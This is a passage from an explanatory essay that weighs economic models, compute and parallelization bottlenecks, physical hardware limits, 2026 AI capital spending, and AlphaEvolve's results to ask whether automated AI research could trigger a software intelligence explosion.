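An r above 1 isn't enough for software progress to keep accelerating by itself, either. Chips are part of research effort in this calculation, and on fixed hardware only the AI labour grows. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by how much research effort responds to better AI and by how much AI improves with better algorithms. The product must exceed 1. They calculate that this requires each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one scale,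 to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, though they think it has been increasing.

Automated research may also have uneven returns. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think such agents can contribute to advanced research by themselves but so far pick only the low-hanging fruit.

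If so, automation could cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that part free, the cost of the run falls only by half. Some methods, such as those that keep chips busier, can also produce only limited gains.

### Experiments need chips

Machine learning is largely an experimental subject. Automated researchers could propose thousands of changes to a model, but to find out which ones work they would usually have to train models, and a company with a fixed stock of chips can train only so many. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson sets out this objection with a formula that economists use for production with two inputs, the constant-elasticity production function:

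Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. Y, K and L all start at 1. The parameter ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. When ρ is negative, the two are complements, meaning each is of limited use without the other.

Take ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, so α = 0.5. With compute fixed at 1, the formula becomes

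Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.2)]^(−5)

As L grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero and the bracket falls towards 0.5. The pace therefore can't rise above 0.5^(−5), or 32 times its starting level, however many researchers are added.

| Research labour | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.8× | 2.4× |
| 100× | 10× | 6.0× | 3.9× |
| 1,000× | 32× | 10× | 4.9× |
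| 100,000× | 316× | 20× | 5.5× |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32× | 5.7× |

Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). A σ below 1 means the inputs are complements. One estimate of σ for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4.

Such small differences in ρ could determine whether rapid breakthroughs are possible. If automation speeds up large and small gains equally, the pace has to rise about sevenfold for an even chance of one year with three breakthroughs, and about tenfold for an even chance of three such years in a row. With ρ = −0.2, the sevenfold rise takes about 150 times as much research labour and the tenfold rise about 1,000 times as much, while with ρ = −0.4 no amount of labour is enough for either. These figures ignore the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would increase the labour needed as research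 went on.

People can be a bottleneck in the same way while automation is incomplete. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the case where AI can do a share s of research tasks. Abundant AI labour can then multiply what the human researchers would achieve alone by at most (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)), where σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is 0.5, the speed-up is at most fourfold when half the tasks are automated and a hundredfold when 90% are. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones, likewise treats the strength of bottlenecks as a main factor in how far AI can speed up a field, along with the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

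### What companies buy when chips get cheaper

A σ estimated from manufacturing may not apply well to AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research from the behaviour of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data on wages, staff, computing prices and training runs between 2014 and 2024 gave them 27 yearly observations.

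Computation became far cheaper relative to researchers over that period. A company should then spend a larger share of its budget on computation if the two are substitutes. If they are complements, it should spend a larger share on people, whose work would otherwise become the bottleneck. The companies shifted their spending towards computation. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that companies use about 2.6% more computation per employee when the price of labour relative to computation rises by 1%. On this evidence, researchers and computation are very good substitutes.

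But the largest models were also growing, so a nearly full-size experiment took more and more computation. Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate, using the number of such experiments a company could run as the input. Each experiment had become more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies still spent a growing share of their money on computation. In this estimate, σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

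Whitfill and Wu think an explosion on fixed hardware is plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require algorithms to make further discoveries so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. So the two estimates lead to opposite forecasts.

Neither is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had one report, which put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at a third of its training compute, and they assumed the same ratio for every company and year. This assumption makes the number of full-sized experiments constant by construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, which is a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. An error of this size would matter little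 if it were the same every year, but nobody knows whether it was. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the later paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson isn't convinced by the economic form of the compute objection. He first objects to borrowing ρ from other industries. Economists usually estimate it where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change the ratio by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also tend to cover short periods, and over longer ones ρ is closer to zero, possibly because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Fast AI researchers might make such changes in days or weeks.

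He also objects that factory data show the effect of changing the number of workers but not their ability. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. More intelligent systems might get more information from each experiment, or stop a failing one sooner.

He also argues that the number of experiments isn't fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic could reply that only nearly full-sized experiments matter. Davidson answers that the number of these the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI chips. Progress didn't slow over that period, as it should have if such experiments were a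 bottleneck.

This is a good argument against the most severe version of the bottleneck, but if part of the measured progress came from using existing methods in larger training runs, a slowdown in discovery could have gone unnoticed.

Davidson considers a ceiling below 10× implausible and one below 30× somewhat implausible. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, such as running smaller experiments and improving every part of the software. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and says that in this range the bottleneck makes little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. But under the formula, the difference is already about threefold with a thousand times as much labour, when the pace is 10× at ρ = −0.2 and 32× at ρ = 0.

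Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. Ho gives a similar outcome a 15% chance, which is within Davidson's range, even though Ho emphasises the bottlenecks and Davidson emphasises the ways around them.

*State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, raises a more practical objection. He thinks AI systems suit quick trial and error towards a narrow target, while much research depends on looking through data, building intuitions and risking a large training run on a hunch. He also doubts that any AI company would give automated researchers free use of billions of dollars' worth of computation, because it is so scarce inside these companies. Companies could loosen that restriction if automated researchers proved effective, so it is a weaker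 limit than a negative ρ.

### Gains that come only with bigger training runs

A company could have plenty of chips for experiments but too little training compute, the computation used to train the final model. This shortage matters if past software progress depended on training runs getting larger. Ho writes in his Epoch AI essay that he knows of no model of a software intelligence explosion that accounts for this dependence. In some models, all progress comes from research effort, and in others it comes from research effort and experiment compute. If larger training runs made existing methods more valuable, some of the gains required no new discoveries. Attributing those gains to research makes the models' estimates of r too high.

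A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. On Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows by 2.4× with every tenfold increase in training compute. The largest training runs grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, or 4.6× a year, so the advantage would have grown by about 1.8× a year without any new ideas. If software progress was 3× a year, discoveries account for only about 1.7× a year, and the r of 1.0 in the table above falls to about 0.5. If progress was 10× a year, r falls from 2.1 to about 1.6. These estimates depend on the extrapolated LSTM curve, which is uncertain.

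Researchers' experience also suggests that an innovation's value depends on scale. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and says that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large. Training on human feedback and training models to reason, by contrast, would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2 but became very important for its successors. However, Ho also observes that AI improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which he thinks is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

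A method that scales much better than today's could still bring a large gain at once on fixed hardware, and Ho allows that this is one way around the bottleneck. The transformer already gave a gain of about 77× at 2017 budgets, and a fixed budget would have prevented only the later growth in that gain. Such a method is hard to recognise because it may look no better than existing ones in a small test, and a company can afford only a few large tests.

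Improvements that work equally well at any scale are easier to test, but most have been small. Better data could also drive progress. Ho suggests that better environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results, might even be enough for an explosion. However, the value of better data may also depend on scale.

Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before he looked into the subject, though he doesn't think the bottlenecks rule it out. This seems fair. The argument from training compute is the strongest objection to a long run of breakthroughs on fixed hardware, but it rests on small experiments and a long extrapolation.

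### Dividing the work

Two identical factories produce twice as much as one, but two research teams that make the same discovery produce barely more than one team would. Trammell (2026) starts from this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks and then combine the results.

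Existing models, such as Davidson and Houlden's simulation, include a penalty for crowding, but in them every doubling of researchers still raises the pace of progress by the same percentage. Enough researchers could therefore make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would need time to design changes, test them and try again.

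He therefore adds a quantity called parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing, coordinating and combining work. One example is Anthropic's software for teams of AI agents. Effective research is then the smaller of the research inputs available and the amount that current tools can use at once.

Suppose a company has 1,000 AI researchers and tools that let up to 10,000 of them work together usefully. If the number of researchers grows tenfold each year and that limit doubles each year, the company has 100,000 researchers after two years but can use only 40,000. After three years it has a million and can use 80,000.

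Research speed is limited partly by serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. During training, for example, each adjustment to a model starts from the result of the last one. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only technical advances, such as faster chips, shorten each experiment. If every breakthrough built on the one before it and needed three months of successive experiments, there could be at most four a year, however many researchers there were. Separate teams could work on independent breakthroughs at the same time, so serial depth would only delay their arrival.

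The rest of the limit comes from coordination. A million researchers each need a different useful task, and they have to learn from one another's results. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training. Automating research could therefore cause a large jump in how many researchers can work together. He thinks a limit would remain, and a fast-growing population of AI researchers might reach it.

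Some duplication is useful when nobody knows which approach will work. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a study for the American air force, recommended running competing projects during the early, cheap stages of development. If each project independently has a 10% chance of success, ten projects have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and 44 have a 99% chance, so another thousand would add almost nothing. Copies of one AI system are also far from independent, so adding more of them helps less than these figures imply. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers could eventually make AI teams more varied in their thinking than human teams, though today's AI teams are much less varied.

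What happens after automation depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves, and Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. It improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow. The limit never takes hold, and the usual models are right.
2. It improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research inputs. Progress still explodes, but later and more slowly.
3. It improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation can raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

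Past growth rates can't show which case applies. Trammell thinks research has usually lacked researchers rather than ways to use them, so the limit has seldom mattered. An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one. His model also allows for progress that doesn't depend on the number of researchers, since each AI researcher could become more intelligent and choose better experiments. He still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion.

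He proposes an experiment to measure the missing quantity. Researchers would give groups of AI agents of increasing size the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT more efficient to train, and compare how far each group gets in a fixed time. Every group would start from the same point, so ideas getting harder to find over a long period wouldn't explain the differences between them. The results would show the group size at which additional agents begin to duplicate one another's work, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much that size changes.

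The NanoGPT speedrun provides a human baseline. According to the news site The Decoder, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster and that each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours. The total is roughly 5,600 hours. Most of that time went into ideas that failed, so a large group of agents might do well just by testing many ideas at once. METR has since given the task to six AI models, but they worked independently, so the test couldn't measure coordination. Even Trammell's experiment would probably understate serial depth, because training NanoGPT takes a tiny fraction of the time needed to train a leading model.

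### Caps and delays

In a METR note (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that they don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Even if all the bottlenecks were real, each would affect a run of breakthroughs differently.

| Brake | Effect on the pace of discovery | Effect on the total gain with fixed chips |
|---|---|---|
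| Harder ideas | Slows it, without a maximum | No cap until methods reach their own limits |
| Experiment compute | Sets a maximum if ρ is negative | No cap, but later gains take longer |
| Training compute | No direct maximum | Caps the gain from methods that need larger runs |
| Parallelizability | Sets a maximum that rises with better tools | No cap |

As ideas get harder to find, progress slows but doesn't stop. In the r model, enough research can produce any improvement, so software keeps getting better even when r is 0.5. Progress stops only when the methods themselves can't be improved further.

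A shortage of compute for experiments caps the speed of progress. At ρ = −0.2, progress is at most 32 times as fast as with today's workforce, and it slows from there as ideas get harder to find. Software could still improve by any amount, given enough time. The cap rises if the company buys more chips or learns to run useful experiments with less compute.

Training compute is the only one of the four that directly caps the total. A method that helps only at a hundred times today's compute budget is of little use to a company that can't increase its budget, no matter how long its researchers work.

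Limits on parallel work cap the speed of research at any given moment. In Trammell's first two cases, better tools keep raising that cap, so the limits cause at most a delay. In his third case, growth can be faster than before but can't keep accelerating.

Research also slows because discoveries take time to put to use. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes how strongly better AI improves research from how long that improvement takes to produce a more capable research system. Suppose a company needs six months to turn its discoveries into a new model that can do research. It can then produce only two generations a year, or six in three years. To average 27× a year, the rate that three threefold breakthroughs a year would produce, each generation would have to be about 5.2 times as efficient to train as the one before.

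## How much room physics, chips, power and money leave

Research can improve AI only up to the limits on how much computation hardware can supply and how little computation software needs for a given result. Physics restricts hardware directly, because every chip turns energy into heat, but it restricts software only loosely. Software will never get an expert's performance out of a pocket calculator, but no physical law fixes how efficient a training method can be, and mathematicians haven't proved a tight lower bound on the computation it needs.

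### The heat from one erased bit

A computer erases a bit, a single 0 or 1, when it resets it to 0 regardless of its earlier value. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that this must release a minimum amount of heat. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Before the reset, the bit could be in either of two states. Afterwards it can be in only one.
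2. The laws of physics never turn two different states of a closed system into the same state, so the difference between 0 and 1 has to survive somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules.
3. Those molecules now have twice as many possible states. Entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of possible states and k is Boltzmann's constant, so their entropy rises by at least k ln 2.
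4. Adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes heat of at least kT ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, Landauer's limit is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Today's chips use far more energy per operation than Landauer's limit. NVIDIA publishes figures for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin AI chips. The site can nominally perform 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second on 4-bit numbers during training, and 2 × 10²¹ when it runs finished models. Dividing the power by these rates gives 5 to 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, or 17 to 25 million times the limit.

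That ratio overstates the room left, because one arithmetic operation erases many bits. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit number loses at least 8 bits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 10 bits per operation, chips that erase bits can't exceed about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, roughly three million times the note's figure for early 2025. Ten is still a very low estimate, because even a small multiplier circuit switches dozens of transistors and loses energy at each one.

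Landauer's limit also applies only to steps that lose information. Flipping a bit loses none, so in principle it need not release any heat, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do everything with such reversible steps. Lloyd therefore derives the ultimate limit from quantum mechanics, where the available energy restricts how fast anything can change state. One kilogram of matter, with its entire mass converted into energy for computing, could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, 29 orders of magnitude more than the whole Rubin site. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, so this limit doesn't help forecast the next few years.

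### What ordinary chips could reach

A more practical estimate comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the kind of transistor circuit in nearly all present-day processors. It loses energy mainly by switching transistors and by charging the wires between them, so the study adds up the two:

energy per operation = q × n + c × l × n × V²

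Here q is the heat from one switch, n is the number of transistors that switch (with one wire charged for each), c is the capacitance of a metre of wire, l is the length of each wire, and V is the voltage. The study estimates how far engineers could reduce each quantity.

| Quantity | Most optimistic | Least optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch (q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation (n) | 30 | 3,000 |
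| Wire capacitance per metre (c) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ farads | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| Length of each wire (l) | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

Even in the most optimistic estimate, a switch releases ten times as much heat as Landauer's limit requires, because a transistor with a smaller energy barrier would keep changing state by accident. The figure of 30 switches comes from a very simple 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors, perhaps a tenth of which switch at any one time. A real chip also has a lot of circuitry to control the calculation.

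By sampling from these ranges, Ho and colleagues estimated a central limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. After an adjustment for number precision, that is 207 times as efficient as the H100, a leading NVIDIA chip in 2023. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so the remaining gain could be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. On NVIDIA's figures, the limit is still 235 to 340 times as efficient as the Rubin site. This gap is larger than the H100's because the two were calculated differently, not because chips have got worse. The Rubin calculation divides by the power of a whole site, while the H100 figure covers only the chip. The H100 figure also assumes a sixteenfold saving from using 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, while the same change on Rubin gives a saving of about 9- to 12-fold.

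The estimate excludes reversible, analogue and optical computing, along with chips that calculate inside their own memory. Any of these might exceed it, but the industry would have to redesign its hardware.

The energy efficiency of graphics chips, which include AI accelerators, has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate a 207-fold gain would take 21 years, so CMOS is unlikely to reach its efficiency limit during a three-year run of algorithmic breakthroughs. Efficiency rises by only about 29% a year, while the computation used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year. Most of that growth came from buying more chips and running them for longer, which depends much more on money and factories than on physics.

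### How far software might go

Forethought's March 2025 note tries to compare software and hardware by how far each could raise effective compute. It sets aside regulation and other human constraints.

| Source of growth | Estimated room | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 10¹²× | Comparison with human learning |
| Better chips | about 10²× with CMOS, 10⁶× near Landauer's limit | Energy per operation |
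| More chips | about 10⁵× on Earth, another 10⁹× in space | Available solar energy |

The last row is the easiest to defend, at least in space, because astronomers know how much energy the sun gives off. The software row is mostly guesswork. It starts from an estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over thirty years of learning. It also relies on the note's assumption that a future model will need 10²⁹ FLOP to reach a similar level, which would make its training 100,000 times less efficient than a person's.

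Davidson and Houlden make the same comparison with a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP. The gap is then 10,000-fold, and they widen it to anywhere from 100 to a million because both numbers are so uncertain. They then ask how much better than a human a learning system could be:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain-sized network | 10× to 100,000× |
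| More time on relevant material | 3× to 10× |
| Better teaching material | 3× to 300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3× to 100× |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3× to 10× |
| A better learning algorithm | 3× to 30× |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3× to 10× |

The low estimates multiply to about 7,000× and the high ones to nearly 10¹⁴×. Davidson and Houlden thought the high figure was extreme and probably included some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10¹⁰×. Adding the gap between the AI and a human gives the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude they use in their simulation.

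The item with the widest range is also one of the least certain. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections, and if it receives one piece of data a second, it gets only about 10⁹ in thirty years. The Chinchilla recipe recommends about 20 pieces of data per parameter, so if each connection counts as a parameter, it would call for two million times as much data. But researchers derived that recipe from transformers, and the paper acknowledges that the brain may have a very different optimum. Treating one second of sight, sound and touch as a single piece of data could also be wrong by a large factor.

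A child also doesn't learn from nothing, because evolution shaped the brain first. The genome can hold only about 10⁹ bits, so its contribution must be fairly compact, and a program could contain something equally compact, though finding it might take a very long search. When improvements to language models have been combined, the total gain has been much smaller than the product of the individual gains, which is a reason to distrust any ceiling calculated by multiplying seven guesses.

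Davidson and Houlden's own reason for scepticism is that nobody has seen gains this large. The biggest they could find was a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. Even the 22,000× estimate for language models from 2012 to 2023 is only 4.3 orders of magnitude. They also report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. If Erdil and Barnett are right, the point where progress would stall matters more to a forecaster than the ultimate limit.

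The comparison with people is the firmer half of the estimate because brains exist. If the numbers are roughly right, they already learn with a hundredth to a millionth of the computation that the hypothetical AI needs. Three threefold breakthroughs a year would improve efficiency 27× annually, or by 4.3 orders of magnitude over three years. By the central estimate, matching the brain would provide 4 of those, so keeping up that pace for all three years would probably require at least slightly exceeding the brain's efficiency, which is more speculative.

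The estimates also refer to greater ability from a fixed amount of training. Davidson and Houlden think the reduction in training needed for the same ability could be much smaller, since no method will train a human-level system with the computation that GPT-4 uses to produce a single word. Very large gains in ability from fixed training are hard to verify. A gain of 10¹¹× on a run of 10²⁸ FLOP means that the old method would have needed 10³⁹ FLOP to match it, and nobody could carry out that run.

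### A ceiling limits the total, not the pace

Suppose software can improve a millionfold before it reaches a ceiling. At 10× a year, that would take six years. If progress were ten times as fast, with a tenfold gain about every five weeks, it would take about seven months. The ceiling limits how much software can improve, but not how quickly.

| Room left | Time at 10× a year | Time at 27× a year | Time at 10× every five weeks |
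|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1 year | 8 months | 5 weeks |
| 10⁶× | 6 years | 4.2 years | 7 months |
| 10¹¹× | 11 years | 7.7 years | 13 months |
| 10¹⁶× | 16 years | 11 years | 19 months |

The room left for improvement also limits the number of breakthroughs. Three breakthroughs a year for three years would make nine. If each is a threefold gain, a millionfold improvement has room for twelve, but a tenfold improvement has room for only two. If Erdil and Barnett are right about where progress stalls, a run of breakthroughs at that rate could begin but would end within the first year.

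Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, put the theoretical maximum speed of progress at around 100 times the recent pace, with effective compute doubling every day or so. They argue that AI systems could invent and test some improvements to an already trained model within a day. At that speed, effective compute would grow by six orders of magnitude in about twenty days. Once improvements to existing models ran out, progress would have to wait for new training runs, which take about three months for a leading model. They don't offer the maximum as a forecast, and say it is hard to estimate how fast progress could get.

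A distant limit can still raise the top speed of progress indirectly, by giving it longer to accelerate. Davidson and colleagues find it fairly plausible that a software explosion happens and then slows after about three orders of magnitude. At 27× a year, the rapid progress would last about two years, and then there would be a long wait for more and better chips.

### Spending and supply in late 2026

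Chips are also the most expensive part of AI progress. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the full year. The Financial Times gives a slightly lower quarterly total of $207 billion. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* quotes that figure and adds that most of the money went on chips and data-centre construction.

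These companies can no longer pay for all of this from their current earnings. Reuters found that Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Oracle took in $542.9 billion in cash from their businesses in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $556.9 billion on capital investments. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports that investment exceeded cash for the first time since 2011. Cash had grown by 29% in a year, while investment had doubled. If both kept growing at those rates for another year, the nine-month shortfall would rise from $14 billion to more than $400 billion.

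Borrowing can cover a gap like that for a while. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) says the same five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, and that Bank of America expects the largest data-centre operators to invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027. LaC News24 is a regional Italian outlet reporting these numbers second-hand, so they deserve some caution. If the forecast covers roughly the same companies, even its upper end means growth of under 60%, compared with 84% in the latest quarter. Investors are also uneasy. Alphabet's shares fell about 13% after its quarterly report, according to Finance.ua.

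Supply is a constraint as well as money. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity. NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 accelerators and 12 petabytes of high-speed memory work out to 2.5 kilowatts and 300 gigabytes per accelerator. A million such accelerators would need 2.5 gigawatts of power and 300 petabytes of this memory. A shortage of chips, memory or power connections can delay a site even if the owner has enough of the other two.

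The price of electricity matters less than whether enough of it can be delivered to a particular site by the time the chips arrive. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. The world as a whole is not short of electricity for AI. Forethought estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used only 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity.

Chip production also responds slowly, because new factories take years to build. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the industry needs roughly a year to make as many AI chips as already exist, based on NVIDIA's revenue from these chips, which had been doubling about every twelve months. If a new method were useful only with ten times the world's current stock of chips, producing them would take more than three years at that rate. A single company could expand its own stock faster by taking a larger share of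 the supply.

At 40% of its nominal speed on 8-bit numbers, the Rubin site could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in three months. Five such sites could together complete, in that time, the 10²⁸ FLOP run that Davidson and Houlden imagine for an AI that automates AI research. So the supply of chips and power doesn't prevent a company from reaching the starting point of their scenario. It only limits how fast hardware could grow afterwards.

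### If spending slows

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a slowdown in spending would probably affect algorithms as well. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the effect with the same kind of growth formula as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, but with experiment compute in place of researchers. If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency settles into a steady rate as well, equal to r times the growth rate of compute. (Here r is the number of doublings in efficiency per doubling of experiment compute.)

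Halving the growth rate of experiment compute therefore halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Because these rates are logarithmic, efficiency gains would fall from the paper's estimate of 3.5× a year to about 1.9× a year. Compute has been growing so fast that the rate would get halfway to its new level within months.

Computing power can keep growing after spending on chips levels off. Suppose a company has doubled its chip purchases every year for many years, so its stock equals about two years of purchases at the latest rate. If it then holds purchases constant, its stock grows by 50% in the first year, 33% in the second and 25% in the third. If algorithmic efficiency rose 3.5× a year while the stock was doubling, and the same relationship held, efficiency would still improve but more slowly each year, by about 2.1×, 1.7× and 1.5×. This ignores worn-out chips, which would make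 the slowdown worse, and better chips, which would soften it.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. They measured ability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. The model projects that systems able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and that systems able to complete them 80% of the time will arrive seven years later than on the earlier trend. They call the scenario mainly illustrative. The dates also depend on a trend that ended in 2025, so the conclusion that slower spending growth delays progress is more reliable than the dates.

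The model's main assumption is that experiment compute is the only thing limiting algorithmic research. Whitfill and colleagues state that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so the results can't count as evidence against one. The researchers also sketch a version that includes human researchers. If researchers and compute matter equally and have been growing equally fast, and only compute growth halves, gains fall from 3.5× to about 2.6× a year, compared with 1.9× when compute is the only limit. Automated researchers might reduce the slowdown further, because better software would increase their number without more chips, but they would also compete with experiments for the same chips. A company could give research a larger share of its computation, leaving less for paying customers, but only until that share reaches 100%.

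Slower growth in spending would also reduce the benefit from methods researchers have already found. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computation, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, may substantially slow algorithmic progress if most gains depend on scale. If the growth rate of training compute halved, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow by about 1.3× a year on their curves, instead of 1.8×. Measured software progress would slow even if researchers kept making discoveries at the same rate.

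## Whether AI systems doing research have raised the rate of discovery

AI systems already do part of the research at the companies that build them, which provides some direct evidence of what automated research discovers and whether it has sped up the field. Most of the figures come from those companies, and outsiders can check few of them.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs by repeated variation and selection. The user describes the problem in ordinary language and supplies a simple first program. The user also supplies an evaluator, which is code that runs any proposed program and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

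1. It picks some of the better programs so far and puts them into a prompt.
2. Language models rewrite them. A fast model tries many ideas, and a more powerful one makes fewer but deeper suggestions.
3. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
4. The results go into a database, which supplies the programs for the next round.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model producing mutations and the evaluator measuring fitness.

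AlphaEvolve started with the bare outline of a program and designed much of an optimisation procedure, which then found a method for multiplying four-by-four complex matrices with 48 multiplications. This is a new discovery about a famous problem, but the gain is small. Strassen's method needs 49 multiplications, so the saving is about 2%. The saving would grow to about 12% on matrices with 4,096 rows if the new method were used on blocks within blocks, as Strassen's is.

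The gains in Google's own operations were also small. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a new rule for scheduling work in data centres recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up one large matrix multiplication, which made that operation 23% faster and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1%. The operation therefore took up only about 5% of training time, and eliminating it entirely would have saved no more than that. About 109 successive cuts of 1% would equal one threefold gain.

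Some later results were larger. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and that the chemistry software company Schrödinger sped up the training and running of its models of the forces between atoms by about 4×. The second result exceeds the threefold threshold for a breakthrough, but only for one company's software, and it may partly reflect how much room for improvement the old version had. Nearly all of AlphaEvolve's practical results are optimisations of existing systems.

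These figures are self-reported, though outsiders have built similar systems that work. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems. People still have to turn a question into something an evaluator can score, which can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting what the system was rewarded for.

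### A 52-fold speedup

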